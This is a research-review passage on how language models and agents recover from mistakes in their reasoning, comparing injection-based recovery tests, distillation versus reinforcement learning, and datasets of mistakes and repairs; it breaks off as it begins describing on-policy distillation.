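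Each of the three R1-Distill models combined a wrong conclusion with a right final answer in between 55% and 78% of its runs on GSM8K, and between 41% and 59% on MATH500, a set of harder problems. These models repaired the reasoning itself in fewer than 6% of GSM8K runs, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43% of runs on GSM8K and 82% on MATH500. The R1-Distill models had only copied traces, while Qwen3-4B had also trained on its own attempts through on-policy distillation. But the two families differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

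Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a hidden critique ability that lets the model detect the error without writing about it. They also tested two other explanations.

- **The model remembers the answer from its training data.** They had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings. The pattern appeared in 69% to 72% of runs for the R1-Distill models and in 49% for Qwen3-4B, so memory can't be the main cause.
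- **The model ignores the trace and solves the problem afresh.** They removed the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to go on. R1-Distill-32B still showed the pattern in 67% of runs on GSM8K, compared with 74% before. When they instead made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", the figure was 63%.

The second test rules out that the model ignores the trace entirely, but a simpler explanation than hidden critique remains possible. The faulty trace still states that Janet eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4. A model could take those numbers from the trace, add them again and get 7 without detecting that the 6 was wrong. This explanation also fits another of their variations, in which they closed the reasoning immediately after the error. Qwen3-4B then went straight to its final answer and was right in 81% of runs on GSM8K.

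They also found that a simple classifier could use activations to tell runs that recovered from runs that didn't. But those activations come from the final answer, which contradicts the trace only in recovered runs, so some difference is expected whatever the explanation for recovery. A steering experiment is more informative. The researchers took the average difference in activations between recovered runs and undisturbed runs, and added it while the model worked. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also made the models better at finding errors in other people's solutions, though Qwen3-4B became slightly more likely to reject correct ones. So the difference is related to detecting errors, even if many of the silent recoveries are only recalculations.

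The final answer alone is not enough to measure recovery. A model can correct a short sum about eggs by calculating it again, but this won't work for a 6,000-token trace whose result it can't work out again in a few lines. Yee and colleagues had already found silent recoveries in models without a separate reasoning phase. When Claude 3 Opus recovered from a small error, it usually gave no sign of having found one, whereas GPT-4 usually made the correction visible.

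### Inserted mistakes and a model's own

A model that handles inserted errors well may still fail when no error is inserted. Yee and colleagues looked at 74 wrong solutions that GPT-4 had produced without interference. Only 7 contained a calculation error that the model then carried forward, the kind of mistake the researchers had been inserting. Another 6 skipped steps in the reasoning.

Tsui tested for the blind spot using mistakes that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases when the same mistakes appeared in a user's message. In that setting, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the inserted school-mathematics errors but only 6.4% of its own mistakes on a collection that includes Olympiad problems. Excluding the collection's two hardest sources raised the second figure to only 12.5%.

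Those few per cent are mistakes the model could have caught and didn't. The rest are ambiguous, because a model that fails in both versions may lack the knowledge to do better. Tsui therefore treats the range as a lower bound on the blind spot's share of real errors, and says the headline figure of 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

Silent recoveries are also much rarer when no mistake is inserted. When Phan and colleagues let their models reason freely on GSM8K, the final answer was right in about 5% to 11% of the cases where the reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. A model would almost never write 3 + 4 = 6 itself, so when that mistake is inserted, it can easily get the sum right the second time. When a model reaches a wrong conclusion on its own, the cause is more likely to be something it can't do reliably, and then a second attempt goes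 wrong in the same way. Both samples leave out mistakes that the models corrected while they were still reasoning, so they understate how often models recover from their own errors overall.

Prefilling requires control over the text in the model's turn, and most closed models did not give these researchers that control. Yang and colleagues could not test OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tsui tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, whose blind spots averaged 52.5% and 41.4%. Nearly all the other evidence comes from open models from 2024 and 2025, many of them small, and it may not hold for the strongest current systems.

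A better test of exposure bias would use the student's own failed attempts. Researchers would pick problems that the student solves only some of the time, cut each failed attempt just after its first mistake, and let the student continue from there many times. The mistakes would then be ones the student makes itself, on problems it can solve. However, somebody would have to find the first mistake in every trace, which injection was meant to avoid.

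## Distilled and reinforcement-trained models on the same recovery test

Most of the models in these injection tests differed in size, family and training, so it is hard to tell whether distillation or RL made a model good at recovering. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, gave the same test to 15 open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some are closely related, such as a student and its teacher, or a student before and after RL. They then trained their own small models, changing one part of the training at a time.

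### Inserting the start of another problem

The test, which they call *recoverability*, has five steps.

1. Pick a question that the model can solve, and keep the trace it wrote.
2. Cut that trace at a chosen point: before the first word, or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
3. Have the same model work on a different question, and keep the first 20% of that trace.
4. Add this second piece after the first, with the phrase "Wait. Let me think" between them, and place everything inside the model's reasoning.
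5. Let the model continue, and check its final answer to the original question.

Suppose a model working on 500 − 17 × 24 has written 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and the text inserted next is the start of a calculation of a triangle's area. Even if that text is correct, a model that continues it will answer the wrong question. A model that recovers goes back to 340 + 68 or starts the subtraction again. The recovery rate here is the share of trials that end in the right answer to the original question.

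The inserted reasoning comes from another question, which guarantees that it leads to a wrong answer, so nobody has to check it for errors. Taking this reasoning from the model itself could have made the test unusually easy or hard, so Li and Goyal also tried reasoning written by five other models. Only one of the 15 average scores changed by more than five percentage points.

A model that returns to the original question still has to solve it. OpenThinker3-1.5B recovered in 93% of trials on questions it had solved in all eight undisturbed attempts, but in 51% on questions it had solved only once in eight. To compare models fairly, Li and Goyal used the same 200 mathematics questions for all 15 models, each of which had solved every question in all eight attempts. Without a distraction, each model would score close to 100% on these.

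A companion test, *guidability*, measures whether a model can build on correct reasoning from a stronger model. Each model attempts problems that it solves at most once in eight attempts on its own, but its reasoning now begins with part of the stronger model's correct trace. On the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten models tested, no model solved more than 9.2%, even though some of the partial traces already contained the answer.

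### Scores by training method

The table gives recovery rates on the shared questions, averaged over the five insertion points. Li and Goyal ran a similar test on programming questions, without LIMO-32B.

| Model | Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1 traces | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL, starting from R1-Qwen-1.5B | 82.4% | 65.1% |
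| DeepMath-1.5B | RL, starting from R1-Qwen-1.5B | 88.0% | 74.6% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | SFT on QwQ-32B traces | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 79.7% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT on QwQ-32B traces, then RL, more SFT and more RL | 71.8% | 46.8% |
| LIMO-32B | SFT on 817 examples | 29.3% | – |
| AM-Thinking-32B | SFT on 2.84 million examples, then RL | 33.4% | 43.0% |

Li and Goyal describe Qwen3-32B as an RL model trained without distillation. But according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, its training began with SFT on filtered responses from QwQ-32B, so it is partly a student too.

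Ordinary benchmark scores do not predict these results well. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score of the 15 models on five mathematics benchmarks (82.6%) but the second-lowest recovery rate in mathematics.

### RL from the same starting model

The first three rows are the table's best evidence that RL improves recovery. DeepScaleR and DeepMath both started from R1-Qwen-1.5B and were trained by RL on different sets of problems. They recover 22 and 27 percentage points more often than that model in mathematics, and 25 and 34 points more often in programming. With 200 trials at each of five insertion points, chance can't explain gaps of this size. Better mathematical ability can't explain them either, because all three models reliably solve the shared questions when nothing is inserted.

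The advantage also persisted when Li and Goyal doubled the length of the distraction, in a version of the test that used separate questions for each model. Averaged over the same four insertion points, R1-Qwen-1.5B fell from 36% to 22% and DeepMath from 60% to 47%.

AM-Thinking-32B shows that RL doesn't guarantee good recovery. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company Beike made the model. After SFT, they ran RL on 32,000 mathematics and 22,000 programming problems, choosing only problems that the model solved some of the time. They sampled 16 attempts per problem and updated the model once per batch, so every attempt came from the current policy. Despite this extensive practice on its own attempts, the finished model returned to the original question only a third of the time. Li and Goyal tested only the finished model. RL may have raised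 a recovery rate that was even lower after SFT, or the long SFT stage may have left habits that RL didn't change.

### Students that recover more often than their teacher

OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained only by imitation, on 1.2 million mathematics and programming examples from QwQ-32B. It recovers more often than both RL models of its size and more often than its much larger teacher. In mathematics, it scores 35 points higher than R1-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size that was also trained only by imitation. This gap is larger than the difference RL made. The two students had different teachers, starting models, and amounts and kinds of data, any of which could explain the gap.

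Size complicates the comparison with the teacher, because smaller models can recover better than larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of OpenThinker3, which also learned from QwQ-32B, has a recovery rate of 85.6% in mathematics, about ten points below the smaller version's. A 32-billion-parameter student might have done no better than QwQ-32B. Yang and colleagues also found that smaller models coped better with short irrelevant passages. But recovery doesn't always fall as size increases. Among DeepSeek's Qwen-based students, it is 60.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, 73.5% at 7 billion and 69.8% at 32 billion.

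Splitting the mathematics scores by insertion point shows where the teacher falls behind.

| Where the distraction starts | QwQ-32B | OpenThinker3-7B | OpenThinker3-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model has written anything | 53.0% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| After 20% to 80% of the trace (average) | 86.4% | 86.6% | 96.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student recovers more often than its teacher on this test, but most of the gap comes from trials in which the trace begins with the distraction, which seldom happens in normal use. Once the trace contains some work on the right problem, the two models recover equally often.

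Nearly all the models did worst when the distraction came first. Li and Goyal suspected that models rely on the opening of a trace, which usually restates the question, so they repeated the test with the first paragraph of the original trace preserved. For distractions at the very start, R1-Qwen-1.5B rose from 44% to 89%, DeepScaleR from 61.5% to 97%, and DeepMath from 71.5% to 99%. At that insertion point, keeping the paragraph raised R1-Qwen-1.5B's score more than either RL run had, even though the paragraph adds no new information. The two RL models' leads over it shrank to eight and ten points.

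### The Qwen3 students

Qwen3-1.7B had the highest mathematics score, 98.4%. Li and Goyal list it as a distilled model, but like the other small Qwen3 models, it first trained on its teachers' outputs and then went through on-policy distillation, which trained it on text it generated itself. Its score therefore does not show that imitation alone can produce nearly perfect recovery.

Two other models among the 15, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, went through the same two phases and recovered in 85.9% and 87.8% of trials. All three did better than Qwen3-32B (71.8%), one of their possible teachers. None of the three had RL of its own. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi point this out for Qwen3-8B in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

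These scores are compatible with the idea that training on its own outputs helps a student recover from errors, even without a reward for the right answer. They don't establish it, because nobody has published scores for these students between the two training phases. OpenThinker3-1.5B came within about three points of Qwen3-1.7B without any training on its own outputs, so the first phase could account for most of these students' ability to recover.

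### Changing only the teacher

The 15 models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one choice, so Li and Goyal ran controlled experiments. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, with a separate copy of each model for each teacher. These teachers have similar benchmark scores, but AM-Thinking recovers far less often than the other two. They used only SFT for training, and every trace led to a correct answer.

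The students' benchmark and guidability scores were similar whichever teacher they had copied, but after 300 training steps, AM-Thinking's students recovered significantly less often than the others (p ≤ 0.005). In a repeat with a 7-billion-parameter student, the gap in recovery rates was significant at every checkpoint.

The students had never seen a teacher respond to an inserted distraction, yet their behaviour after one depended on which teacher they had copied. Imitation-learning theory allows for this but doesn't predict it. Since all the traces were correct, poor recovery can't have come from wrong final answers in the data. It may come from habits that also appear in correct traces, such as how often the teacher returns to the question or gives up a line of thought, but the experiment doesn't identify which habit is responsible.

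This result is compatible with OpenThinker3 recovering more often than QwQ-32B. The controlled experiment compares students of different teachers, and teachers that recover more often produce students that recover more often. It doesn't show that a student's recovery rate has to stay below its teacher's.

### Adding RL after SFT

For the second experiment, Li and Goyal started with the weak recoverers, the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students of AM-Thinking. By step 400 of SFT, these students had stopped improving on the benchmark and on both tests. Li and Goyal trained the step-400 versions by RL on MATH8K, a set of about 8,000 mathematics problems, with the same group-comparison algorithm as DeepSeek. As a baseline, they continued SFT to step 500.

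| Measure | Gain from RL, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 15.3 to 28.9 |
| Guidability | 8.3 to 8.7 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 5.4 to 7.6 |

Recovery improved much more than accuracy did, and the gains closed the gap with the students of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. This is stronger evidence for RL than the comparison between released models, because the continued SFT run makes it unlikely that extra training alone explains the gains.

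Li and Goyal suggest that RL exposes a model to its own messy attempts and rewards those that recover, whereas SFT shows it mostly successful demonstrations. They did not test this explanation. A direct test would need a control in which the student trains by SFT on its own correct attempts. This would help separate the effect of practising in its own states from the effect of penalising failures.

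The RL training did not include the inserted distractions, and a model solving a problem by itself hardly ever switches to an unrelated one. The students must therefore have learned something more general than how to handle this test, perhaps to keep checking their work against the question. But the students of the two better teachers had reached a similar recovery rate without RL, so for these small models, copying a different teacher worked about as well as RL.

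*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that RL brought accuracy back up in models that SFT had trained on corrupted reasoning. The paper suggests that even corrupted traces teach a stable format, and that RL can then teach the model to reason correctly within it. But the paper measured accuracy on whole problems, so its models may have learned to avoid mistakes without getting any better at recovering from them.

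### Training on fewer examples

LIMO-32B comes from a line of work which holds that a few hundred carefully chosen examples are enough to teach a model to reason. To find out whether small datasets cause poor recovery, Li and Goyal trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter base model by SFT on four sets of traces:

- the full MATH8K set, with traces from QwQ-32B;
- the same set with LIMO's 817 examples added;
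- LIMO's examples alone;
- 600 examples from MATH8K with the hardest problems and long traces.

Recovery was unstable after training on the two small sets, though not always worse. Checkpoints with nearly the same benchmark score had very different recovery rates. With the two large sets, checkpoints with equal benchmark scores recovered about equally often. LIMO-32B's 29.3% may therefore depend partly on which checkpoint its developers happened to release, and it is weak evidence that imitation itself produces fragile models.

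The amount of data can't fully explain the differences in recovery. AM-Thinking had 2.84 million SFT examples, more than twice as many as OpenThinker3, but recovered about a third as often in mathematics.

### A distraction is different from a mistake

A student that has written 340 + 68 = 398 is still working on the right problem and has to find one false statement among true ones. In Li and Goyal's test, the inserted reasoning can be entirely correct, and the model only has to recognise that it belongs to another question. Yang and colleagues found that large models recognise an irrelevant passage far more easily than an incorrect one. The effect of keeping the opening paragraph also suggests that the recoverability test largely measures how well a model keeps to the original question. A score of 95% doesn't measure how often the same model would correct the 398.

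The joining phrase may also matter. "Wait" often introduces a correction in a reasoning trace, so a model has some reason to rely on what follows it. Here the phrase introduces the distraction. When Tsui instead put "Wait" after an error, it helped models correct themselves.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' own reasoning at fixed points and found that changes in style, as well as errors in content, can impair recovery. Style is less likely to have affected Li and Goyal's scores, because they changed little when other models wrote the distractions.

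### Continuing from a correct prefix

A later study, *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses "recovery" in a different sense. It gives a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a teacher's verified correct solution, with no mistake or distraction inserted, and samples four continuations from each point. *Prefix recovery* is the share of these 12 continuations that reach the right answer.

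The study measured recovery in three Qwen3 models on the same 1,000 solutions, before the distillation it goes on to examine. Half the solutions were labeled "fragile" and half "robust", based on how well the smallest model did on them.

| Student | All solutions | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| 4B | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

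The purpose is to identify which correct solutions a particular student can use. For the smallest student, the gap between robust and fragile solutions was 66 percentage points when the student saw a quarter of the solution and 23 points when it saw three quarters. So fragile solutions mostly contain steps that this student can't yet take by itself. Li, Guo and colleagues also found that matching the teacher's full token probabilities improved the 0.6-billion-parameter student by 4.3 points on Olympiad problems but did not improve the 4-billion-parameter one. They suggest measuring prefix recovery before using that kind of training.

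Larger students do better when they continue from a correct prefix, whereas Qwen3-1.7B recovered from distractions more often than larger models in its family. These results are consistent under the two-state model of slips and repairs. A correct prefix puts the student on track, so its score depends mainly on whether it can complete the remaining steps without slipping, while a distraction puts it off track, so its score depends on whether it gets back.

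Prefix recovery also tests the student only in the teacher's states, so it doesn't measure exposure bias. A student could complete all 1,000 solutions from the teacher's correct working and still answer 102 after writing 398 in its own solution.

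## Supervised training on examples of mistakes and repairs

The students in Li and Goyal's experiments trained on ordinary traces, which contain a mistake and its repair only where the teacher happened to make a mistake and fix it. Developers can also build datasets in which every example contains both. The early ones came from computer programs, which can produce any number of flawed solutions and mark exactly where each flaw is.

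### Search traces with dead ends

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of training text on Countdown, a puzzle in which numbers are combined using arithmetic to reach a target. For the first, they wrote 12 programs that search the possible combinations in different orders, and recorded 500,000 searches, including dead ends. Only about 57% of these searches reached the target. For the second, they used the same problems but gave only a direct, correct solution to each.

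They then trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on each set, for the same number of updates. The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions, even though the search data contained only 285,000 correct solutions and the clean data contained 500,000.

The scoring favours searching because an output counts as correct if the right path appears anywhere in it. The search model can try many combinations in one output, whereas the other model has learned to offer one. Continuing after a failed attempt is a form of recovery, but a dead end in Countdown is easier to spot than an arithmetic error. Even if every step is correct, the model can see that an attempt failed by comparing the result with the target. A student that mistakenly writes 340 + 68 = 398 has no target to compare it with. The search model made about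 two arithmetic errors per search, and its score doesn't measure whether it caught them.

*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) uses dead ends from the model's own searches instead of those generated by the programs. It appends the steps of a known optimal solution to the model's unsuccessful searches and fine-tunes the model on the combined text.

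### Mistakes followed at once by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied false steps instead of dead ends. They used computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in each room of a school. The arithmetic is easy, but the solver must calculate the quantities in the right order because each depends on others. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity too early. A program inserted such mistakes into correct solutions at a chosen rate, each followed immediately by a retraction and the right step.

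Models pretrained on this text solved more problems than models pretrained on the same number of tokens without errors. Within a reasonable range, accuracy rose with the share of steps that had an inserted error, even up to 50%.

Models trained on solutions with inserted mistakes and repairs still wrote mostly correct steps, possibly because the mistakes varied. Suppose half of all steps start with a mistake, spread evenly over ten wrong quantities. The right quantity then has a probability of 50% and each wrong one only 5%, so a model that writes the most probable step gets it right. Ye and colleagues also found no need for *masking*, or leaving the wrong steps out of the loss so that training doesn't make them more probable.

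The same data helped much less when used only after pretraining. Ye and colleagues took models pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tuned them on mistakes and corrections with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Fine-tuning all the parameters did improve accuracy, given enough data, but it amounted to more pretraining.

Detecting errors took far less training than correcting them. A simple classifier, applied to the activations of a model trained only on correct solutions, predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. But when the model had made a mistake, the classifier detected it only about 60% of the time.

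Differences in pretraining may explain why late training failed for Ye and colleagues' models, while in Tsui's study fine-tuning on 5,306 traces taught Llama-3.1-8B to correct many inserted errors. Llama had already been trained on a large amount of human writing, which contains at least some corrections, whereas Ye and colleagues' pretraining data contained none. Fine-tuning may be enough to bring out a skill that a model partly learned in pretraining, but not enough to teach it from scratch.

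Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler substitute for realistic mistakes. They copied a random later step of the solution to an earlier point and labelled it a mistake. This worked nearly as well as the carefully constructed errors. It probably helped that these models typically err by jumping ahead, so the copied steps resembled their own mistakes.

### The best number of backtracks

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of backtracks in each training example. They define a backtrack as one complete recovery, in which the reasoning enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid decision and continues correctly. For Countdown and Sudoku, they took the wrong branches from a solver's search tree. For Arc 1D, where the player infers a rule that changes a row of coloured cells, they used a program that tries a wrong rule first. They fine-tuned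 small models on these examples and then trained them by RL. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Puzzle | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Countdown | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size also did best with no backtracks on Arc 1D, one on Countdown, and five or ten on Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracks. Three puzzles are weak evidence for a general rule, and the Sudoku results are erratic. The smaller Qwen model scored 14.4%, 0%, 28.9% and 0% as the number of backtracks rose.

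Every score was measured after RL, so the experiment shows which examples prepare a model well for RL, not what imitation achieves alone. On Countdown, the smaller Qwen model's output averaged 109 tokens when the training examples had no backtracks and 796 when they had one. One backtrack would not add nearly 700 tokens, so RL probably taught the model to backtrack repeatedly. RL achieved almost nothing when the researchers shuffled the example traces so that they no longer matched their questions.

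In a small test on mathematics problems, a stronger teacher model rewrote correct solutions to include one invented mistake, its discovery and its repair. A model with 0.5 billion parameters that was first trained on the rewritten solutions solved 25.7% of problems after post-training, compared with 20.8% when it was first trained on the originals.

### The student's own failed attempts

The next step is to collect the mistakes from the student. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, did this with DeepSeek's 7- and 14-billion-parameter students. Each student attempted about 3,000 mathematics problems eight times each. The researchers cut each failed attempt off halfway, had the same student continue from there five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. In the arithmetic example, they would keep a half-finished attempt containing 398 if one of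 the continuations still arrived at 92.

The student then trained by SFT on these repaired attempts, and the researchers masked the failed openings.

For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of the student's own correct attempts, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. These are the 7-billion-parameter student's scores.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva |
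|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.0% | 30.0% | 37.6% |
| Own correct attempts | 54.3% | 34.7% | 46.7% |
| Own failed openings with successful continuations | 56.7% | 37.5% | 47.8% |

The student wrote all of this text, so the advantage of the repaired attempts can't come from training on its own output alone. But the advantage is small. AIME has 30 problems, so 2.8 percentage points is less than one problem per exam, and on Minerva, training on the correct attempts gives most of the same gain.

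The advantage might not come from learning to recover, either. Nobody checked that the first half of each failed attempt contained a mistake. If the mistake came later, the example is an ordinary correct solution. The repaired set also contains only problems the student sometimes gets wrong, so its problems are probably harder on average. Chen and colleagues measured final accuracy, not how often the student recovered.

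*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where an exact checker can identify a failed branch. In one task, the model must find a path through a network but sees only the moves available from its current position. A legal move may lead to a dead end several steps later. The researchers let a 0.6-billion-parameter student explore, and turned each failed branch into a training example whose target is a command to return to an earlier choice. With 300 training problems, the student solved 76.5% of new networks, compared with 3.8% after training on successful paths alone.

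The large gap is unsurprising, because the task practically requires backtracking and the successful paths never demonstrate the backtracking command. Recovery is also easier here than in an ordinary trace, because the software deletes the failed branch from the model's context when the model backtracks. In some versions, it leaves only a short note about what went wrong.

### A controlled comparison on computer tasks

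Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison in *CUA-Recovery*, using agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent's mistakes here can stay in a file or database long after it makes them. In one run, an agent misread a list of ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies.

The researchers joined existing office tasks into longer ones, where each task's result feeds into the next, and ran a reference solution to get the right value at each step. Six agents attempted these longer tasks. For each failed run, the researchers found the root cause, which is the earliest wrong action that the agent did not undo and without which the task could still have been solved. They corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes, replayed the run to the root cause or up to 25 steps past it, and had an agent continue from there without telling it that anything was wrong.

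They report three measures.

- **Error-Awareness Rate** is the share of runs in which the agent expresses recognition, early in its reasoning after taking over, that something went wrong in the previous work. A language model judges this, and the agent doesn't have to identify the right mistake.
- **Rubric Score** is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent meets.
- **Pass@3** is the share of cases in which at least one of three runs meets every requirement.

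The student was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the six agents. To make training data, the researchers had it continue from failures on a separate set of tasks, with a hint that identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, they gave it a more detailed hint, and then a third. If the student still failed, a teacher model tried once. The first continuation that completed the task became a training example, with the hint removed. The student trained on the resulting 8,577 examples by ordinary SFT.

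As a control, Hu and colleagues trained the same starting model on successful runs of the same tasks, with the same total number of tokens. The table gives results on failures that the untrained student produced, averaged over the takeover points. The last column covers ordinary tasks that the agent starts from the beginning.

| Training examples | Error-Awareness Rate | Rubric Score | Pass@3 | Pass@3 from a clean start |
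|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Failures and repairs | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Training on successful runs raised the Error-Awareness Rate by 3.7 percentage points, while training on failures and repairs raised it by 15.3. Both sets came from the same tasks and had the same number of tokens, so extra practice with the applications can't explain the difference. Supervised learning can therefore teach a model to detect errors in work it has inherited, but examples of success are much less effective for this.

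Agents often identified a mistake but left the affected data unchanged. Among the six agents before training on repairs, runs in which the agent recognised the error passed the final check 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for other runs. After training on repairs, the student completed only 1.9% of the tasks, and about half of its gain in Rubric Score also appeared with training on successful runs.

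Like Tsui's benchmark, the Error-Awareness Rate would not penalise a student for reporting errors where there are none. However, results from a clean start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5%, and on web tasks outside the training environment, Pass@3 rose from 24.1% to 34.9% (28.4% with successful runs). These gains make it less likely that the student learned only to report errors. Better recovery could account for them, because a student that starts from the beginning still makes mistakes along the way.

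The two training sets may also differ in who wrote them. The student wrote most of the repairs with the help of hints, but other agents probably produced most of the successful runs, since the student rarely completes such tasks unaided. Part of the advantage could then come from training on text closer to what the student would write anyway.

### A teacher that takes over after a failure

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the teacher to write all the repairs. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted tasks by typing commands into a Linux terminal. When it failed, the researchers saved the state of the machine and the record of the session, and the teacher continued from the saved state. The teacher was told that the attempt had failed but not which tests it had failed, so it had to work out what was wrong and fix it.

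Filtering left about 10,000 successful repairs, and the student trained on 6,000 of them. The loss covered only the teacher's tokens. After training, the student solved 23 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (25.8%), up from 18 (20.2%).

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the failures. Xie and colleagues did not train a comparison student on the teacher's successful runs from a clean start, and a gain of five tasks is about what one might expect from copying a much stronger model. The training examples also include a message that the previous attempt failed. The student is therefore trained to repair work already marked as faulty, while Hu and colleagues' student has to detect the fault first.

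Xie and colleagues then added RL from saved failures. During training, they kept some of the student's latest failed sessions, had the student make 16 new attempts from each, and rewarded the attempts that completed the task. This avoids a weakness of the fixed dataset, whose failures come from the untrained student and become less typical as the student improves. The final model solved 34.8% of the benchmark, compared with 28.0% for a model trained with standard RL. But it recovered from no more than 32% of its errors in any category except misuse of commands.

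### Who made the mistake and who wrote the repair

Mistakes can also come from outside the model. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted tool failures, such as timeouts and malformed responses, into agents' runs and had GPT-5 write the recoveries. Their full system also looks up similar failures while it runs. Without this lookup, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these examples recovered from 73.3% of tool failures, compared with 33.5% for one trained only on successful runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 48.6% and 49.2%, so training on recoveries alone gave it no advantage. Timeouts are also easier to detect than arithmetic mistakes, which produce no error message.

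The datasets differ as follows.

| Dataset | Who made the mistake | Who wrote the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Search programs | Search programs |
| Ye and colleagues | A program | A program |
| Cai and colleagues, puzzles | Solvers and scripted rules | Solvers and scripted rules |
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics | Teacher | Teacher |
| Vuddanti and colleagues | Researchers, as tool failures | Teacher |
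| *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* | Student | Taken from a known solution |
| Beresnev and colleagues | Student | A checker sets the point of return |
| Xie and colleagues, supervised stage | Student | Teacher |
| Chen and colleagues | Student | Student, filtered by the final answer |
| Hu and colleagues | Six agents, including the student | Mostly the student with hints, otherwise a teacher |

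The methods in the lower half of the table use a supervised loss, but they train the student on states that it, or a similar agent in Hu and colleagues' case, reached by making a mistake. They are therefore closer to DAgger, which collects the expert's actions in the learner's states, than to copying a teacher's traces.

The data from Xie and colleagues come closest to a round of DAgger, since a teacher acts in a state that the student reached. But the teacher keeps control until the task is done, so the later states result partly from its own actions. Chen and colleagues use no expert, so their student can learn only repairs that it already makes occasionally, about once in five tries. With the hints in Hu and colleagues' method, the student can also learn repairs that it would seldom find unaided.

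Models' own mistakes differ from the ones people write into training data. Hu and colleagues classified the root causes of 619 failures by their six agents, and only 19.1% were faulty actions such as a misplaced click or a typing error. Most of the rest were errors of planning or perception, or failures to stop at the right time. In samples from two existing datasets, faulty actions made up 84.3% of the causes where the mistakes were human and 71.2% where they were injected. The agents' mistakes also took a median of 17 steps to become visible, while the injected ones were visible at once. A student trained to undo a bad click has therefore had little practice at finding a wrong assumption made 17 steps earlier.

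That is a reason to expect student-made mistakes to work better as training data, but none of these experiments tests it directly by changing only who made the mistake. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Xie and colleagues report that their agent solves 34.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, while TermiGen-32B, a terminal agent trained on mistakes written by hand, solves 19.3%. But the two agents started from different models, and only Xie and colleagues' agent had RL from its own failures.

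Beresnev and colleagues provide some evidence on DAgger's other feature, the repeated collection of new mistakes as the student changes. Their method alternates between training the student and letting it explore. They also trained a fresh copy of the starting model once, on the final dataset this produced. On small Sudoku puzzles of mixed difficulty, the student trained in rounds solved 82% and the fresh copy 69%, compared with 65% after training on correct solutions alone. Training on failures collected from other versions of the model therefore gained the fresh copy only 4 points, while the student trained in rounds gained 17. The rounds may also have helped by giving the student more training in total or an easier order of examples. With a different exploration method on the hardest puzzles, the two approaches scored 54% and 55%.

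## Teacher feedback on the student's own attempts

A fixed set of repairs goes out of date as the student changes. On-policy distillation avoids this by collecting new attempts throughout training. The teacher can process these attempts quickly because it only scores them. A model needs one forward pass per token to write a solution, but it can score every token of a finished solution in a single pass.

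### One training step

In the version that Thinking Machines describes, each training step has four parts.

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
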